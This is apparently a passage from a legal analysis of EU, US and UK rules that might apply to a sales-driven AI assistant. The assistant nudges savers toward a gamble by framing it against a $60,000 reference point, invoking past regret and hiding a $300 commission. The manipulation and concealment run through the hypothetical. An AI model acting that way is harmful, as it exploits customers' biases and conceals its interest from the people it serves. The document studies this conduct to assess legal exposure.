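Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of their behaviour and significant harm, but not an appreciable impairment of their ability to decide. The Commission thinks it can cover people who are heavily in debt, but not feelings anyone might have, such as loneliness, so it probably doesn't cover regret or loss aversion either. The rule would be relevant if a company aimed the sales-driven answer at indebted customers.

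Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but left both provisions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

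Companies that break the Article 5 bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, but they concerned the safety of general-purpose models, training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office oversees assistants whose provider also built the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest, which would include a bank's assistant that runs on another company's model.

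### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is a more likely basis for a case against the sales-driven answer. It covers companies' dealings with consumers and doesn't require significant harm. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision, even if the information is true. A company can also break the rules by leaving out information that consumers need or by hiding its commercial intent. Failing to disclose the $300 commission probably breaks these rules, since many customers would trust the answer less if they knew about it.

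In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair people's decisions, even though the law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed and observant. A practice can therefore be unfair even if a careful person could resist the bias it uses. The case concerned an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Italian court had asked about the effect of framing the offers this way. The Court held that offering the two together is not aggressive or unfair in all circumstances, so authorities have to show why a particular presentation is unfair.

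Article 25 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to banning manipulation itself. It prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are called dark patterns. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmark.

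But Article 25 probably doesn't apply to the savings case. It covers online platforms, which store their users' information and make it available to the public, whereas an assistant normally answers one person in private. The article also exempts small companies and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. An assistant built into a large marketplace could be part of a platform's interface, but its sales messages to consumers would mostly fall under the directive.

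Since June 2026, another directive has applied similar wording to companies that sell financial services at a distance, whether or not they run a platform. Member states must act against at least one of three practices: making some choices more prominent, repeatedly asking people to reconsider, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. None of these clearly covers setting a reference point. The directive also generally gives customers who deal with a chatbot the right to ask to deal with a person before they sign.

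Investment firms face a stricter standard. Under EU rules, what they tell clients must be fair, clear and not misleading, and must indicate the risks fairly and prominently whenever it mentions benefits. An answer that advertised the $60,000 and left out the $46,000 would break this rule, but the sales-driven answer gives both.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (William Fry, 2026) explains that the Act's ban on dark patterns would cover every business that deals with consumers, not only platforms. A companion proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

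The proposed Digital Fairness Act lists 52 practices that would always be unfair, including ten dark patterns, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). One example in Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is making customers click "I don't like good deals" to leave a mailing list. The reminder of last year's regret applies similar pressure, but it comes before the choice and doesn't shame the customer for refusing. It is also unclear whether a sentence that a model writes counts as interface design.

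The proposal's disclosure power is less noticed than other parts but may matter more for framing. Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that a court or authority could require a company to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumers' behaviour. A company that had tested several wordings and kept the one that sold most might have to hand over the results. That would make it easier to prove how a frame affects consumers, but it could discourage companies from measuring the effect.

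The proposal also has rules for AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has otherwise let it act alone. This would address the hidden commission directly, but William Fry points out in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the proposed article excludes financial services. It also wouldn't cover an assistant that only describes the options and leaves the purchase to the consumer.

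The proposed Digital Fairness Act is not law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. According to the Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published around the time of the proposal, the Act is not expected to be in force before the end of 2028. Until the Act applies, the 2005 directive remains the main general rule.

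### The United States

The United States has no federal law against manipulation in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair practices:

- A practice is **deceptive** if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and the point is important enough to affect their choice.
- A practice is **unfair** if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh the injury.

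The hidden commission could make the sales-driven answer deceptive, particularly if the assistant presents itself as impartial. Unfairness is much harder to show, because customers have all the figures and can avoid the gamble, and the FTC doesn't ordinarily treat emotional distress alone as a substantial injury. The FTC's power doesn't extend to banks. A separate law prohibits abusive practices in consumer finance, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on the company to act in their interests. The sales-driven assistant fits that description fairly well if it behaves like an adviser. Industry rules also require brokers to keep their communications fair and balanced.

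The FTC has acted against dark patterns mainly when people bought something they didn't intend to buy or couldn't easily cancel. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million after the FTC alleged that confusing buttons had led players to make unwanted purchases. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

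The Amazon settlement bars the company from labeling the button for declining Prime "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which frames refusal as a loss. But this was one term in a settlement about unwanted subscriptions, so it doesn't establish that such wording is unlawful by itself.

California has the most specific rule on balanced choices. Under its privacy regulations, choosing the more private option must not take longer or be harder than choosing the less private one. A banner offering "Accept all" and "More information" fails this test because it has no equally easy way to refuse. Whether an interface breaks the rule depends mainly on its effect, though the company's intent is also a factor. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because the company's website let people accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to reject them. The rule would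 apply to an assistant's request to use someone's chats for marketing, but not to a choice between savings products.

State laws on chatbots cover only some forms of manipulation:

| State | What the law does | Would it cover the sales-driven answer? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Prohibits bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something; a 2025 law adds safety rules for companion chatbots | Not if the assistant admits to being an AI; the 2025 law excludes bots used only for customer service |
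| Texas | Prohibits AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime | No |
| Utah | Stops mental health chatbots from using what users tell them to select or tailor advertisements | No, but a similar rule for finance would |

Utah's rule doesn't require proof of deception or harm. If it applied to savings, the assistant could not use the customer's regret to sell the gamble, even if its figures were accurate.

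### The United Kingdom

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps most of the tests that the UK inherited from the EU directive. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court.

Financial firms must also follow the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires them to act in good faith. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm acts in bad faith if, for example, it exploits customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. Of all the rules here, this one comes closest to addressing the problem with the sales-driven answer. But it applies only to regulated firms, and the FCA must judge when a firm has exploited a bias rather than described a product in an appealing way.

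### The same frame with the commission disclosed

The hidden commission and the reminder of past regret cause most of the legal problems. Suppose the company discloses the commission and drops the reminder, so the assistant says, "The safe option would leave you $8,000 short of the $60,000 you could have. The gamble gets you there or leaves you with $46,000, at even odds. We earn $300 if you choose the gamble."

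| Rule | Original answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably lawful: the technique may be manipulative, but significant harm is doubtful | Probably lawful |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Lawful unless it exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities | The same |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably unlawful because of the hidden commission | Probably lawful |
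| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably doesn't apply | The same |
| FTC Act | Possibly deceptive, probably not unfair | Probably lawful |
| California's privacy rules | Don't apply | The same |
| UK Consumer Duty | Probably unlawful | Uncertain |

These are predictions, since no court seems to have decided a case like this. The revised answer may still move a loss-averse customer from the safe option to the gamble. The disclosure might make some customers more cautious, but it doesn't change the reference point.

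Rules against deception don't fit well because the revised answer states the outcomes, the odds and the company's interest. Rules based on harm don't fit well either, because the gamble pays more on average than the safe option.

A lawyer could still argue that the frame itself misleads. Sher and McKenzie's experiments suggest that people draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of words, so a customer might take the comparison with $60,000 to mean that most people reach that amount. This argument is possible under EU law, where accurate information can still count as misleading, and the FTC has long used surveys to find out what people conclude from advertisements. But the lawyer would need evidence that customers believed something false, and a framing gap shows only that people chose differently. The argument is also weaker when the answer states the odds.

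### Proposals for closing the gap

Regulators and critics disagree about how much the law should do. The Commission's 2024 review led to the Digital Fairness Act, but lawyers summarise the review's findings differently. The Legal 500 reports that it found existing consumer law not effective enough against current and emerging harms, while Lewis Silkin reports that it found the law broadly effective but increasingly strained by some digital practices. Some in the industry question whether businesses need another layer of rules.

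*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) argues that Article 5 of the AI Act protects people too little and proposes revising both of its manipulation bans. The paper also identifies three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from research in psychology and behavioural economics. A list like this would help authorities recognise a technique, but it wouldn't help with the savings case unless lawmakers also lowered the threshold for harm.

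Sunstein is more cautious about a general ban. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation takes so many forms that a society committed to free markets and free expression would find it very difficult to regulate as such. He thinks the case for legal action is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing people's deliberation. On that view, lawmakers could start with paid recommendations and leave most one-sided descriptions alone.

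The First Amendment also limits American lawmakers because it protects truthful advertising. In 2017 the Supreme Court considered a New York law that let shops offer a discount for cash but not impose a surcharge for cards. The Court held that the law regulated speech, because it controlled how shops described their prices, and sent the case back to a lower court. New York's highest court later interpreted the law as allowing shops to use the word "surcharge" as long as they displayed the full card price in dollars.

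That solution could also work for assistants. A rule could allow the comparison with $60,000 but require any assistant that sells an investment to state each possible final balance and how much it differs from the customer's current holdings. Authorities could check compliance without proving intent, deception or harm. The company could still put its preferred comparison first, so the rule would probably reduce the framing effect rather than remove it.
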